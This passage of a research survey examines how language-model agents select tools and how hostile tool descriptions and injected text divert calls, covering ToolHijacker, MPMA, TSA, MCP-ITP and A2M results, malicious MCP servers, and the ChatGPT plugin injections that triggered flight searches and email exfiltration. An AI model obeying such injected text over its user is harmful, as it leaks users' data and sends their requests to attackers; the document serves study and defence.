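Nestaas and colleagues argue that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off if everyone makes it. In Wang's figures for nano, the four kinds of praise together multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 23, so a tool that promotes itself against one plain rival would win about 96 of 100 requests. The table shows each side's requests after subtracting the cost of promotion, which is assumed to equal the value of 5 requests.

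| | FareDesk stays plain | FareDesk promotes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kayak stays plain** | Kayak 50, FareDesk 50 | Kayak 4, FareDesk 91 |
| **Kayak promotes** | Kayak 91, FareDesk 4 | Kayak 45, FareDesk 45 |

Kayak does better by promoting whether FareDesk stays plain (91 instead of 50) or promotes (45 instead of 4). FareDesk faces the same choice, so both promote and finish with 45, although each would have had 50 if neither had promoted. Wang calculates that promoting remains each side's best move until it costs 92 percent of a tool's fair share, or 46 requests in this example.

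The loss in this version is small, because a sentence of praise takes almost no effort to write. Nestaas and colleagues found a more serious loss with four competing products. Each gained by promoting itself, whatever the others did, but the search services recommended all of them less often as more of them promoted themselves. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. When several news plugins made extreme claims, it went back to a neutral news plugin or used none.

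Ordinary praise might not reduce overall tool use in this way. Wang's models had to call one of the two tools in every trial, so the experiment couldn't show a drop. Wang's estimate also depends on list order. Praise multiplied nano's odds of choosing a tool by about 5 when the tool was listed first and by about 130 when it was listed second.

### Which explanations fit the data

A tool's position in the list has the clearest effect, especially when little else distinguishes the tools. When Faghih and colleagues gave models two identical tools, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2 percent of trials and the second in 13.6 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. Li and colleagues tested two order-placing tools that differed only in name, and all five models picked the first in at least 92 percent of trials.

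A clear reason to choose one tool can remove this effect. When a request asked to copy another person on an email and only one tool had a field for this, all five models that Li and colleagues tested picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

Position bias can change direction even for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two identically described tools in 79 percent of Wang's trials, but always picked the first in Li and colleagues' order-placing tests when only names or descriptions differed. The two studies used different tasks, and only Wang required the model to call a tool, so it is unclear what caused the reversal.

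In the earlier test for hijacking, FareDesk's 70 requests out of 100 could come from list order alone if the platform always lists it first. A researcher has to rotate the order before attributing the result to wording.

**Similarity to the request** also has support. Blankenstein and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of selection, but the correlations are weaker than that suggests. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between a tool's share and the similarity of its API description to the requests was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Only the first two were statistically significant, out of 21 correlations calculated for seven features and three models. About one in 21 would pass the usual threshold by chance. All seven features together explained less than 40 percent of the variation in shares for any model.

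Experiments that changed the text give stronger evidence. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the descriptions of the tools and their inputs, about 45 percent of Gemini's selections shifted to other tools. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group but had almost no effect in another.

Li and colleagues instead changed the request, giving a code repository and its owner separately in some cases and as a single path in others. When the request used a single path, all five models favored a tool with separate fields less strongly, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with one field. The match between request and tool seems to depend more on meaning than on shared words, because "receiver" never appeared in the email requests and the tool with that field still competed well.

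**Familiarity from training** can create a preference, but there is little evidence that it explains existing ones. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. That tool's share of selections rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, still below the 20 percent that an even split among five tools would give.

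Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling tools' names affected models' selections less, and less consistently, than altering their descriptions. This suggests that models don't choose tools mainly because they recognize them. Older tools, which have had more time to appear in training text, were if anything slightly less popular, although that correlation could be due to chance.

Famous names may sway the choice. In Nestaas and colleagues' trials, Bing Copilot recommended real cameras from established brands 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.0 percent for invented cameras without any manipulation. The researchers attribute this to brand recognition, but the real cameras also had genuine product pages and reviews for the model to read. Faghih and colleagues compared pairs of tools with identical functions. When one tool's description claimed that OpenAI trusted it, o4-mini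 correctly used that tool in 76.0 percent of trials and the original in 8.8 percent. The difference across all ten models was much smaller, at 55.1 to 39.4 percent.

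## How reliably can a hostile tool take another tool's requests?

A developer who adds a superlative to a tool's description is guessing at what will make the model choose the tool. An attacker can instead test many descriptions and keep the one that wins the most requests. In experiments, descriptions found this way have won more than 90 percent of the requests for a task, even from models the attacker had no access to. But in all of these experiments, the hostile tool is already among the tools the model can choose from, and getting it there is a large part of a real attacker's work.

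### The attacker's aim as a formula

People ask for the same thing in many ways. One user types "cheap flight to Oslo" and another "I need to be in Oslo on Friday", and an attacker who wants flight searches has to win both with a single description. Shi and colleagues, who split tool selection into a shortlist and a final choice, write this aim as an optimization problem. Let q₁ to qₘ be m differently worded requests for one task, and let d be the hostile tool's entry in the library D. The attacker looks for the d with the highest value of:

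Success(d) = (number of requests qᵢ for which E(qᵢ, Shortlist(qᵢ)) = d) ÷ m

E is still the language model, but the shortlist now comes from a library that includes d. If the hostile tool receives four of the task's five wordings, Success is 80 percent. Researchers then measure the same percentage on requests not used to choose d and report it as the attack success rate.

The hostile tool has to get through both steps of selection, so the rate is a product:

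Attack success rate = P(shortlisted) × P(picked, if shortlisted)

Different text works best at each of the two steps, shortlisting and selection. Shi and colleagues wrote one half of the hostile description for the retriever and the other half for the model, then tested each half alone. On one task with GPT-4o, the half written for the retriever got the tool shortlisted every time, but the model picked it for only 5 percent of requests. The half written for the model got the tool shortlisted for 65 percent of requests, and GPT-4o picked it for 63 percent of all requests, or nearly every time it was shortlisted. With both halves together, GPT-4o picked the tool for 99 percent of requests.

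### Why the attacker doesn't need the target

Computing Success(d) requires a retriever and a model, but they don't have to be the ones under attack. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the task and the public guidelines for tool developers. This attacker can't see users' requests, the other tools in the library or the length of the shortlist, and can't query the target's retriever or model. The attacker writes some requests and tool descriptions and tests them on publicly available models that stand in for the target's.

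Stand-ins are useful only if different models prefer similar descriptions. Blankenstein and colleagues found such agreement among most of their models in ordinary tool choice. Shi and colleagues tested for it with hostile descriptions, using eight models as both stand-ins and targets. Average success ranged from about 95 to 99.5 percent, depending on the stand-in. In the least successful of the 64 pairings, a description prepared on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, drew 70 percent of requests from Claude 3 Haiku.

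They tried a second version of the attack that uses the stand-in's internal calculations as well as its answers. Its success depended more on the choice of stand-in, and the worst pairing succeeded only 34 percent of the time. Both comparisons cover a single task, so they show that the attack can transfer between models but not how transfer varies with the subject.

### One hostile entry among thousands

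Shi and colleagues ran the main test of their attack, ToolHijacker, on two public benchmarks: MetaTool, with 199 tools taken from ChatGPT plugins, and ToolBench, with 9,650 tools from the RapidAPI marketplace. They chose seven tasks from each, wrote 100 requests per task and added one hostile tool to the library.

Against GPT-4o, the version of the attack that needs only a stand-in model's answers diverted 96.43 percent of requests to the hostile tool on MetaTool and 85.14 percent on ToolBench. Without an attack, GPT-4o picked a suitable tool at least 98 percent of the time on both benchmarks. The lowest success rate across all eight target models and both versions of the attack was 70 percent, for Claude 3 Haiku on ToolBench.

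A library of thousands of tools gave little protection. On ToolBench, the hostile tool made the five-tool shortlist for 95 percent of requests, and GPT-4o must have picked it about 89 percent of the time when it was there. Changing the retriever also made little difference on the one task where Shi and colleagues compared four retrievers, since each shortlisted the hostile tool every time.

Cruder attacks did much worse. When a tool's description contained only an order to choose it, GPT-4o chose it for 4 percent of requests on MetaTool. The description didn't mention topics such as flights or weather, so the retriever seldom shortlisted the tool. A retriever therefore offers some protection against careless attackers, but very little against those who also describe the task well.

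### Winning requests for money

Many users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have only a few tools installed, and their software shows the model all of them, so an attacker has no retriever to get past. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with an attacker who has a commercial motive. The attacker runs a paid MCP server, or a free one that carries advertising, and earns more each time a model picks that server over a competitor's. The server may still do its job well.

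The tests covered eight kinds of server, including weather, web search and cryptocurrency prices, with five models and ten requests per server. Each manipulated server competed with five others that did the same job. A blunt claim of superiority at the start of the description won every request in almost all settings. A more discreet version used four styles borrowed from advertising, and its success varied widely between models. Averaged over the styles, it won 91.88 percent of requests from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.75 percent from DeepSeek-V3, 73.75 percent from Qwen3, 62.81 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.19 percent from GPT-4o.

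Wang and colleagues compare these rates with 16.67 percent, the share each server would get if the model chose evenly among six, but they did not measure how unevenly the models chose before any manipulation. Many of the results look like all-or-nothing preferences. With one advertising style, GPT-4o picked the manipulated server for every web search, for one weather request in ten, and never for the other six kinds of server. With results this uneven, an average of 22 percent can't establish that the wording affected GPT-4o.

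Manipulating a tool's description also helps less when most competing tools do the same. A further test used eight time servers, six with manipulated descriptions and two with plain ones. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always picked a plain server, and Wang and colleagues report that these models' explanations cited its straightforwardness. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still picked manipulated servers. Nestaas and colleagues saw a similar return to a neutral plugin in 2024.

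The sums at stake are smaller than Wang and colleagues suggest. They estimate that the blunt version could shift about $248,000 a year among web-search servers alone. The largest item in their calculation is $310,250 in yearly fees for Brave Search, based on 170,000 installations, 1 percent of users paying, ten calls a day and $5 per thousand calls. Those inputs give $31,025. Correcting that item and adding a fifth server that their total omits lowers the estimate to about $92,000, which still depends on guesses about how many users pay and how many competing servers they install.

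### The comparison from 2026

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, compared these methods with one of their own, which they call TSA. They consider a hostile tool that imitates a particular legitimate one, so they add a condition to the optimization problem. The attacker maximizes Success(d) subject to:

Difference(d, b) ≤ η

Here b is the legitimate tool's description, Difference measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, and η is a small limit. The condition matters because some programs show users a tool's description and ask for approval before calling the tool, so an obvious instruction to the model would reveal the attack to them.

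They used Llama 3.3 70B as a stand-in to prepare the TSA and ToolHijacker descriptions, and offered each model 10 or 20 tools without a retriever. Two methods in the table are new here. One adds a tag marking the description as important, and the other, AMA, tunes a tool's name and description to make the model more likely to choose it. GAPMA is the discreet version of the attack by Wang and colleagues. The first two columns show results for the stand-in on TSABench, a set of 144 real MCP tools that Dai and colleagues assembled. The third comes from MCP-Atlas, where each task takes three to six tool calls. The last two average the results for four other models on two benchmarks.

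| Method | 10 tools | 20 tools | Multi-tool tasks | Other models, 10 tools | Other models, 20 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance tag | 48.22% | 37.58% | 31.6% | 47.60% | 47.51% |
| GAPMA | 43.26% | 34.04% | 26.1% | 39.27% | 35.63% |
| AMA | 73.05% | 71.63% | 43.0% | 64.72% | 62.85% |
| ToolHijacker | 75.17% | 74.46% | 73.7% | 67.73% | 68.35% |
| TSA | 88.65% | 80.14% | 80.1% | 81.91% | 80.40% |

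TSA's highest rate came from GPT-5, which it had not used as a stand-in. With 10 tools on TSABench, GPT-5 picked the hostile tool for 92.13 percent of requests. The lowest of the eight results behind TSA's 10-tool average was 74.46 percent, for a Qwen coding model. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model in the comparison, picked the hostile tool for 75.18 percent of requests on both benchmarks.

On the stand-in, every attack method did worse with 20 tools than with 10. On the other four models, TSA's rate dropped by only about 1.5 points, and ToolHijacker's average rose slightly. GPT-5's rate fell from 92.13 to 85.10 percent on TSABench but stayed at 90.07 percent on MetaTool. Larger libraries may not be a defense, because they also make models less accurate when nobody is attacking. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right tool 81.7 percent of the time from 10 tools, 76.2 percent from 20 and 62.5 percent from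 40.

Adding legitimate competitors reduced the attacker's share more clearly. TSA's success rate fell from 88.65 to 75.88 percent when three legitimate tools could serve the request instead of one. An attacker can also add tools, since a single MCP server can offer several. Three hostile tools together received 95.03 percent of requests when competing with one legitimate tool.

### What a success rate of 90 percent means

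These rates should be compared with different baselines. In most of Dai and colleagues' tests, only the original tool and the hostile imitation fit the request, so an unedited copy would receive about half of the requests. The importance tag and GAPMA did no better than that with 10 tools. TSA's 75.88 percent against three legitimate tools is in one sense its more impressive result, because an even share would have been 25 percent.

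Without an attack, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right TSABench tool for 81.7 percent of requests. During the attack, it picked TSA's imitation for 88.65 percent. The two figures come from different sets of requests, so the 7-point gap isn't precise, but it suggests that TSA's descriptions made the imitation at least as easy to match to a request as the original.

The samples are small. Dai and colleagues kept three requests per task for the final test, and nearly all their single-tool percentages are consistent with a total of 141 requests. With that many requests, a rate of 88.65 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, or more if the three requests for a task tend to succeed or fail together.

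Results from ten requests per server are even less stable. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt GAPMA and ran it on four of the original servers, GPT-4o picked the manipulated time server for 90 percent of requests, up from none in the original figures they cite. For web search, the rate fell from 100 to 60 percent.

Success in these experiments also means only that the model selected the tool. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for a harmful attack: a user installs the tool, the model selects it, and its code does something malicious. The paid servers that Wang and colleagues describe make money just by being selected. For a thief, the third condition matters most, because a tool running on the user's computer can read the same files as the model's software, including stored passwords.

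An attacker trying to steal data may need the model to call the hostile tool only once. If a model picks that tool for 22 percent of requests, as GPT-4o did on average in the MPMA tests, the probability of at least one call in ten requests is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92 percent. This assumes that the model's choices are independent. If the model always picks the tool for web searches and never for anything else, the outcome depends only on whether the user searches the web.

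### The whole chain

The share of all users' requests that a hostile tool receives also depends on how many users have it:

P(diverted) = P(available) × P(shortlisted, if available) × P(picked, if shortlisted)

Suppose an attacker publishes a copy of Kayak's flight search, and 10,000 Kayak users each make one request. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Situation | Available | Shortlisted | Picked | Requests diverted |
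|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users must install the copy, which has an optimized description | 2% | 95% | 85% | 162 |
| Users must install the copy, which has a plain description | 2% | 95% | 50% | 95 |
| The model searches an open registry that lists the copy, with an optimized description | 100% | 95% | 85% | 8,075 |

In the first case, the attack captures about 81 percent of requests from users who installed the copy, and 1.6 percent of requests overall. Better wording raises the number of captured requests from 95 to 162, but persuading twice as many people to install the tool would double that number. An attacker in this position may gain more from a convincing store page than from improving the text the model reads.

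The third case removes that limit because the model can search a public registry and use what it finds, without anyone installing anything. A laboratory success rate is then much closer to the share of requests the attacker would receive, and whoever decides what enters the registry controls the first probability. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX, a security company, found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers.

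### Hostile servers outside the laboratory

Criminals have published hostile MCP servers, but in the documented cases they deceived whoever installed the tool. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what The Hacker News (2025) described as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. The server, postmark-mcp, was a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and it copied the name of an official tool for sending email through the Postmark service. According to iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found*, the publisher built trust over 15 versions before adding a line that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, confirmed the impersonation. If a user had installed the copy instead of the original, the model could not choose between the two.

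In a second case, the harm came even earlier. The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) describes attackers who cloned a server that connects AI assistants to Oura ring health data, created at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the clone look credible, and submitted it to MCP Market, a public directory. Launching the download installed password-stealing software whether or not a model ever called the tool. Antipov's *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (July 2026) describes an npm worm that steals developers' keys and uses a fake MCP server to spread through AI coding assistants.

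Sometimes a model makes the installation decision itself, which brings these cases closer to diversion. Coding agents can install MCP servers from npm by name. Many official packages there have a prefix that identifies the publisher, while the same name without the prefix may be free for anyone to claim. In June 2026, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, recorded several packages that exploited this:

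- OSV's *MAL-2026-5476* (2026) covers "mcp-server-fetch", a name that coding agents commonly use;
- OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) covers "mcp-server-github", which squatted on the name to intercept installations of the official GitHub server and sent details of the user's computer to an outside address;
- OSV's *MAL-2026-5477* (2026) covers the same trick with the design program Figma.

Agents do make mistakes that such packages could exploit. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98 percent of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from its training data. In one example, the user asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an archived one instead of the one GitHub maintains. The 98 percent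 figure does not measure how often agents choose badly, because the researchers looked only at sessions involving abandoned servers. They had seen no attacks that used those servers' flaws. People make similar errors. UpGuard (2026) found mistyped and near-identical server names among 18,000 public configuration files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Surveys of public servers have also found suspicious or unsafe descriptions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an audit of 414 internet-facing MCP servers that classified 47 of them as cases of tool poisoning, the practice of hiding instructions in a tool's description. Such instructions can serve many purposes besides attracting requests. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat name squatting as a proven threat based on community reports of poisoned descriptions in two registries, Smithery and Glama. Such reports can show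 that someone tried to influence a model, but a record of the model's choice is needed to show that a request was sent to the wrong tool.

None of these cases is a documented example of a hostile tool using its description to take requests from another tool installed beside it. Dai and colleagues came closest to a field test. They published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform and simulated a user with Cline, a coding program that supports MCP. They report a 100 percent success rate but not the number of trials, and they did not attack real users.

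Experiments have therefore clearly shown that a tool can deliberately divert requests when the model chooses which tool to call, but no real-world cases have been documented. The lack of cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Investigators found the email theft and the password stealer by examining code, but a server whose operator only wants competitors' fees can have clean code, and its users still get their weather forecast.

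## Can text read during a task send a later call to the wrong tool?

A prompt injection in text that a model reads during a task can send a later call to the wrong tool. The hostile tools in the last section used their own descriptions to compete for requests. Here, the diverting text is on a web page, in another tool's response, or in the description of a tool that the model never calls.

### One context for everything

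Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a set of security tests for MCP, write what the model has in front of it at step t of a task as:

cₜ = (h, p, Sₜ, R≤ₜ)

Here h is the platform's fixed instruction, p is the user's task, Sₜ is the set of tool descriptions and input fields available at that step, and R≤ₜ is every tool response so far. The model picks its next action based on all of cₜ. Training may lead it to give h and p more weight, but nothing outside the model stops a sentence in R≤ₜ from affecting the next call as much as a sentence in p would.

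*MCPTox* (2025) points out that text in a tool's description reaches the model before it calls anything, while text in a tool's output reaches it only after a call. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*.

### The web page that searched for flights

In spring 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text read during a task can trigger a call to the wrong tool. In his post *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), a user asks ChatGPT to open a web page, and text on that page makes ChatGPT call the Expedia plugin and look for flights the user hadn't asked for.

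Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes an independent repeat. The reporter added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii to the end of a copied article, then asked ChatGPT to summarize it with WebPilot, a plugin that reads web pages. ChatGPT summarized the article correctly, then wrote that the user had mentioned wanting a flight to Hawaii, and it called Expedia without asking permission. Expedia returned three flights with booking links but booked nothing. ChatGPT had attributed the web page's request to the user, a mistake to expect when web text and user messages arrive in one context. The reporter warned that such text might work only half the time or less, but did not measure this.

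Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site or device. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a later post on his blog Embrace the Red, describes both as cases of a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority has tricked it. In Rehberger's attack, a web page that couldn't call Expedia itself used ChatGPT's ability to do so.

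On May 19, 2023, Rehberger demonstrated an attack more harmful than triggering a flight search. The programmer Simon Willison described it that day in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. A web page opened through WebPilot made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin, then send a summary to an outside address with a second WebPilot call. Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in, so that ChatGPT couldn't give the confirmation itself.

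Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* contrasts plugin attacks in ChatGPT with request forgery in browsers. In ChatGPT, injected text could make a plugin fetch private data and then make the model pass it on, so reading data is a risk as well as changing it.

The problem persisted after the 2023 plugins. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found a way to make ChatGPT leak data from connected services such as Gmail and GitHub. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

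### A calendar request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected two fictional tools, a calendar called Daybook and a scheduling service called MeetBoard. The user types, "Book a call with my lawyer for Thursday at 3 p.m. if I'm free."

1. The model calls Daybook and asks for Thursday's events. This is the right tool.
2. Daybook returns three events. One is an invitation from a stranger, and its notes claim that new appointments also have to go to MeetBoard. Daybook is honest and has only returned what the calendar contains.
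3. The harness adds the whole result to the context.
4. The model writes a call to MeetBoard with the lawyer's name and the time of the appointment. **The user could notice here**, if the platform shows the tool's name and the data before it sends them.
5. The harness sends the call, and MeetBoard's operator now has the details.
6. The model creates the event in Daybook and tells the user that the call is booked.

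The platform's instruction, the user's request and the tool descriptions stayed the same between the first call and the fourth step. Only R changed, so the stranger's note is the likely cause of the extra call. Someone with access to the record can test this by rerunning the task several times without the note, since a model's choices vary between runs.

The disclosure can't be prevented after step 5, and step 6 gives the user no reason to suspect it because the appointment appears in the calendar as expected. The model's final answer might mention MeetBoard, as ChatGPT announced its flight search in 2023, but it doesn't have to. If the text had instead made the model book only through MeetBoard, the user would at least find the appointment missing from the calendar.

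### Descriptions that work without a call

AMZPRO was a ChatGPT plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. The plugin's description told ChatGPT always to reply in English. On July 27, 2023, Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plugin and asked in Urdu for a product description for a shoe. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but here it replied in English and kept doing so for the rest of the session, even though it never called AMZPRO.

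The instruction may have been meant only for Amazon listings, and it didn't divert any requests. But it shows that a tool's description can affect a conversation even when the model doesn't select the tool. Iqbal and colleagues counted six plugins that could potentially take over a session.

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes using the same property to interfere with another tool. The company connected Cursor, a program for writing code with a language model, to a trusted email server and a hostile one. The hostile server offered only a tool for adding numbers, but the tool's description contained false rules about sending email. Cursor's agent then addressed every message to the attacker, even when the user had specified someone else. This wasn't strictly a diversion, because the right tool handled the request.

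*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tool descriptions that change which tool the model calls. In its attack, the user's request calls for an ordinary tool, such as one that reads files. The attacker wants the model to call a more powerful tool on the same legitimate server, such as one that writes files. The attacker supplies a third tool, whose description is meant only to get the model to call the second tool instead of the first.

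As with ToolHijacker, a program searches for the best description without seeing real users' requests or the attacked model's internals. Here it tries to maximize the share of requests for which the model calls the powerful tool. One language model proposes descriptions, a second tries them on sample requests, and a third judges whether they look malicious. The results guide the next round of proposals.

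Li and colleagues tested the descriptions on 548 cases from MCPTox, a collection built on 45 real MCP servers, using 12 combinations of model and settings. The table shows nine of these combinations. Its last column shows how often hand-written descriptions from MCPTox achieved the same aim. The remaining cases, not shown, ended in a refusal or a call to some other tool.

| Model | Called the powerful tool | Called the attacker's tool | Called the right tool | Powerful tool, hand-written text |
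|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.2% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 48.2% |
| o1-mini | 82.9% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.6% | 18.8% | 5.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 69.9% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 28.8% | 21.7% | 48.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 45.3% | 2.3% | 51.5% | 32.5% |
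| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 16.5% | 53.7% | 29.8% | 8.0% |

The automated search improved on the hand-written text by more than 10 points in eight of the 12 settings, but hardly at all for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. Li and colleagues count a call to the attacker's own tool as a failed attack because they wanted that tool to stay unused, but such a call also diverts the user's request. With reasoning off, Qwen3-235B called the right tool in only 29.8 percent of cases, although by their count the attack succeeded in 16.5 percent.

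Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate, and turning on reasoning raised the official attack success rate for all three sizes of Qwen3. The evidence on size is weaker, because the largest model, Qwen3-235B, resisted better than the 32B version whether reasoning was on or off. The same was true for the hand-written descriptions. Reasoning also made Qwen3-235B more likely to call the right tool, by about 22 points. Each setting was run only once, and several of the models were old by the time of the study.

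### First attract the call, then steer what follows

A hostile tool can combine both routes, with a description that wins the first call and a response that influences the calls after it. A different team, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, express the attacker's aim as a product:

Value of the tool = P(called) × E(progress toward the attacker's goal, if called)

The method first looks for a name and description that attract calls. It then writes a response, runs the task, and revises the tool based on what the model did. The tests used LiveMCPBench, which has 95 everyday tasks and 70 servers with 527 tools. The researchers developed the hostile tools on GLM-4.6 and tried them unchanged on four other models.

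The attacks had four goals. One was to waste computing by provoking repeated calls, which raised GLM-4.6's costs to 32.4 times the normal level and the other models' costs to 2.7 times on average. The table covers the other three goals, except that "Called" is the average over all four. The last column is the share of tasks each model failed with no attack.

| Model | Called | Secret key taken | Settings altered | Task derailed | Ordinary failures |
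|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 93.6% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 92.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.5% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 56.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.4% | 18.9% | 23.7% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.5% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 0% | 0% | 22.0% | 24.3% |

GPT-5 called the hostile tool more often than any other model except GLM-4.6, but it never completed the theft or the change of settings. An attack can therefore get its tool called without controlling the next call, and that control carried over to new models much less well. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 40 tasks, and a true success rate of around 7 percent could still produce no successes in 40 attempts, so the zeros don't prove immunity.

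Derailing a task comes closest to this section's question, but it includes both making the model pick the wrong tool later and making it stop early, and the results don't separate the two. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2, the derailment rate is lower than the rate of ordinary failures. The model that scored the attacks was told to count only failures caused by the hostile tool, but that is hard to judge when a quarter to half of tasks fail anyway. GLM-4.6's derailment rate of 92.9 percent is far too high to be explained by ordinary failures.

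A further test supports the view that the returned text steered the model. When the researchers restricted what GLM-4.6 could do after reading untrusted tool output, it still called the hostile tool in more than 80 percent of tasks with these three goals, but derailment fell from 92.9 to 11.1 percent.

Newer models can still be attacked through text from tools. Birhan and colleagues tested nine models in the same harness, and attacks that entered through servers and tools succeeded 62.5 percent of the time on average. The rate was 44.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 61.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 73.9 percent for Grok 4.3. An attack could count as successful if the model accepted false content or made an unsafe call, so these figures don't measure how often calls were diverted to the wrong tool.

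### How the two routes differ

| | Description of the chosen tool | Description of a tool never called | Text read during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker must control | A tool that the model can choose | Any tool whose description the model reads | A page, message or tool response that the model reads |
| Effect lasts | While the tool is available | While the tool is connected | Usually until the conversation ends |
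| Record of calls shows | The attacker's tool | Only legitimate tools | The tool that returned the text, then an unexpected call |

An attacker who uses a web page or a calendar invitation doesn't have to publish a tool or persuade anyone to install it, which was the main obstacle for the hostile tools in the last section. But the attack can work only if the model reads the text during a task and a suitable second tool is connected, as Expedia had to be for Rehberger's page to work.

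A tool's description affects every conversation in which the platform loads it, while text in a tool's response normally has to reach the model again in each new conversation. Within one conversation, though, text the model reads once can affect later answers. When a Tom's Hardware reporter pasted in text with a hidden instruction to add a link, ChatGPT kept adding the link to later answers.

The record of calls is most misleading when the diverting text is in the description of an unused tool, because every call goes to a legitimate tool. To find the text, an investigator needs a copy of all the descriptions the model had at the time. A current copy may not match, since a server can change its description after the user has approved it, as Invariant Labs warns. A web page can change too, but if the harness saved the tool's response, the text is still in the record just before the call it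 caused.

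## What keeps a request on course to the intended tool?

A request is safest when the user names a tool and the platform sends the request there without the model choosing. But users often leave the choice to the model, and even when they name a tool, text that the model reads during a task can change later calls. Some defences therefore apply when a directory lists a tool, when the model selects one, or when the harness makes the call. Others keep one tool's text apart from another's. Most catch crude attempts or limit what a hostile tool can gain, but none of those tested reliably stops a well-written hostile tool description.

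### What the directories forbid

OpenAI bans plugin text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins, in any field the model can read. A tool's description may not favor or disparage other services, encourage the model to pick the tool over a rival's, or recommend using it more broadly than the user's request calls for. Expedia's 2023 instruction to use its plugin for every travel request would break the last rule. Tool names may not be promotional, and OpenAI lists "best" and "official" as examples of words to avoid.

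These rules are hard to apply because OpenAI also requires each description to say when the model should use the tool. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether a sentence informs the model or promotes the tool. OpenAI makes this easier for a plugin's subtitle and general description, where it prohibits both unverifiable claims and comparisons with other products. In Wang's experiments, a superlative helped a tool about as much as a verifiable fact did, so a developer who obeys this rule can still compete well by stating facts.

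Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* similarly requires that descriptions of the tools it lists for Claude be narrow and unambiguous. They must not conflict with other listed software or interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Under Anthropic's *Review criteria*, a description also fails if it tells Claude to promote products or services.

By default, Anthropic checks a submission with an automatic scan and lists it as a "Community" connector. Only "Verified" connectors get a slower review in which people test every tool. The labels don't change how the tools run. Anthropic picks candidates for the slower review by how useful they seem to Claude's users, so a rarely used copy of a popular tool might never reach a human reviewer.

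The official MCP Registry, a public catalog of MCP servers that is still in preview, is much more permissive. Its *Moderation policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work. They treat marketing as spam only in narrow cases, such as when a description is stuffed with marketing copy and the server does something unrelated. A working flight search with a boastful description can stay, and so can any number of servers that do the same job.

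Users can report a server that impersonates a legitimate service, and the registry's maintainers can then block it, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when the registry opened. However, a removed entry's details normally remain available to other programs with the status "deleted", and each marketplace that copied the entry has to remove it from its own list.

Some tools never go through a public directory. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes a Developer Mode that lets a company's administrator add custom apps to ChatGPT. Each employee must still link an account before using such an app, and OpenAI tells administrators to monitor for prompt injection themselves.

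### Proof of who published a tool

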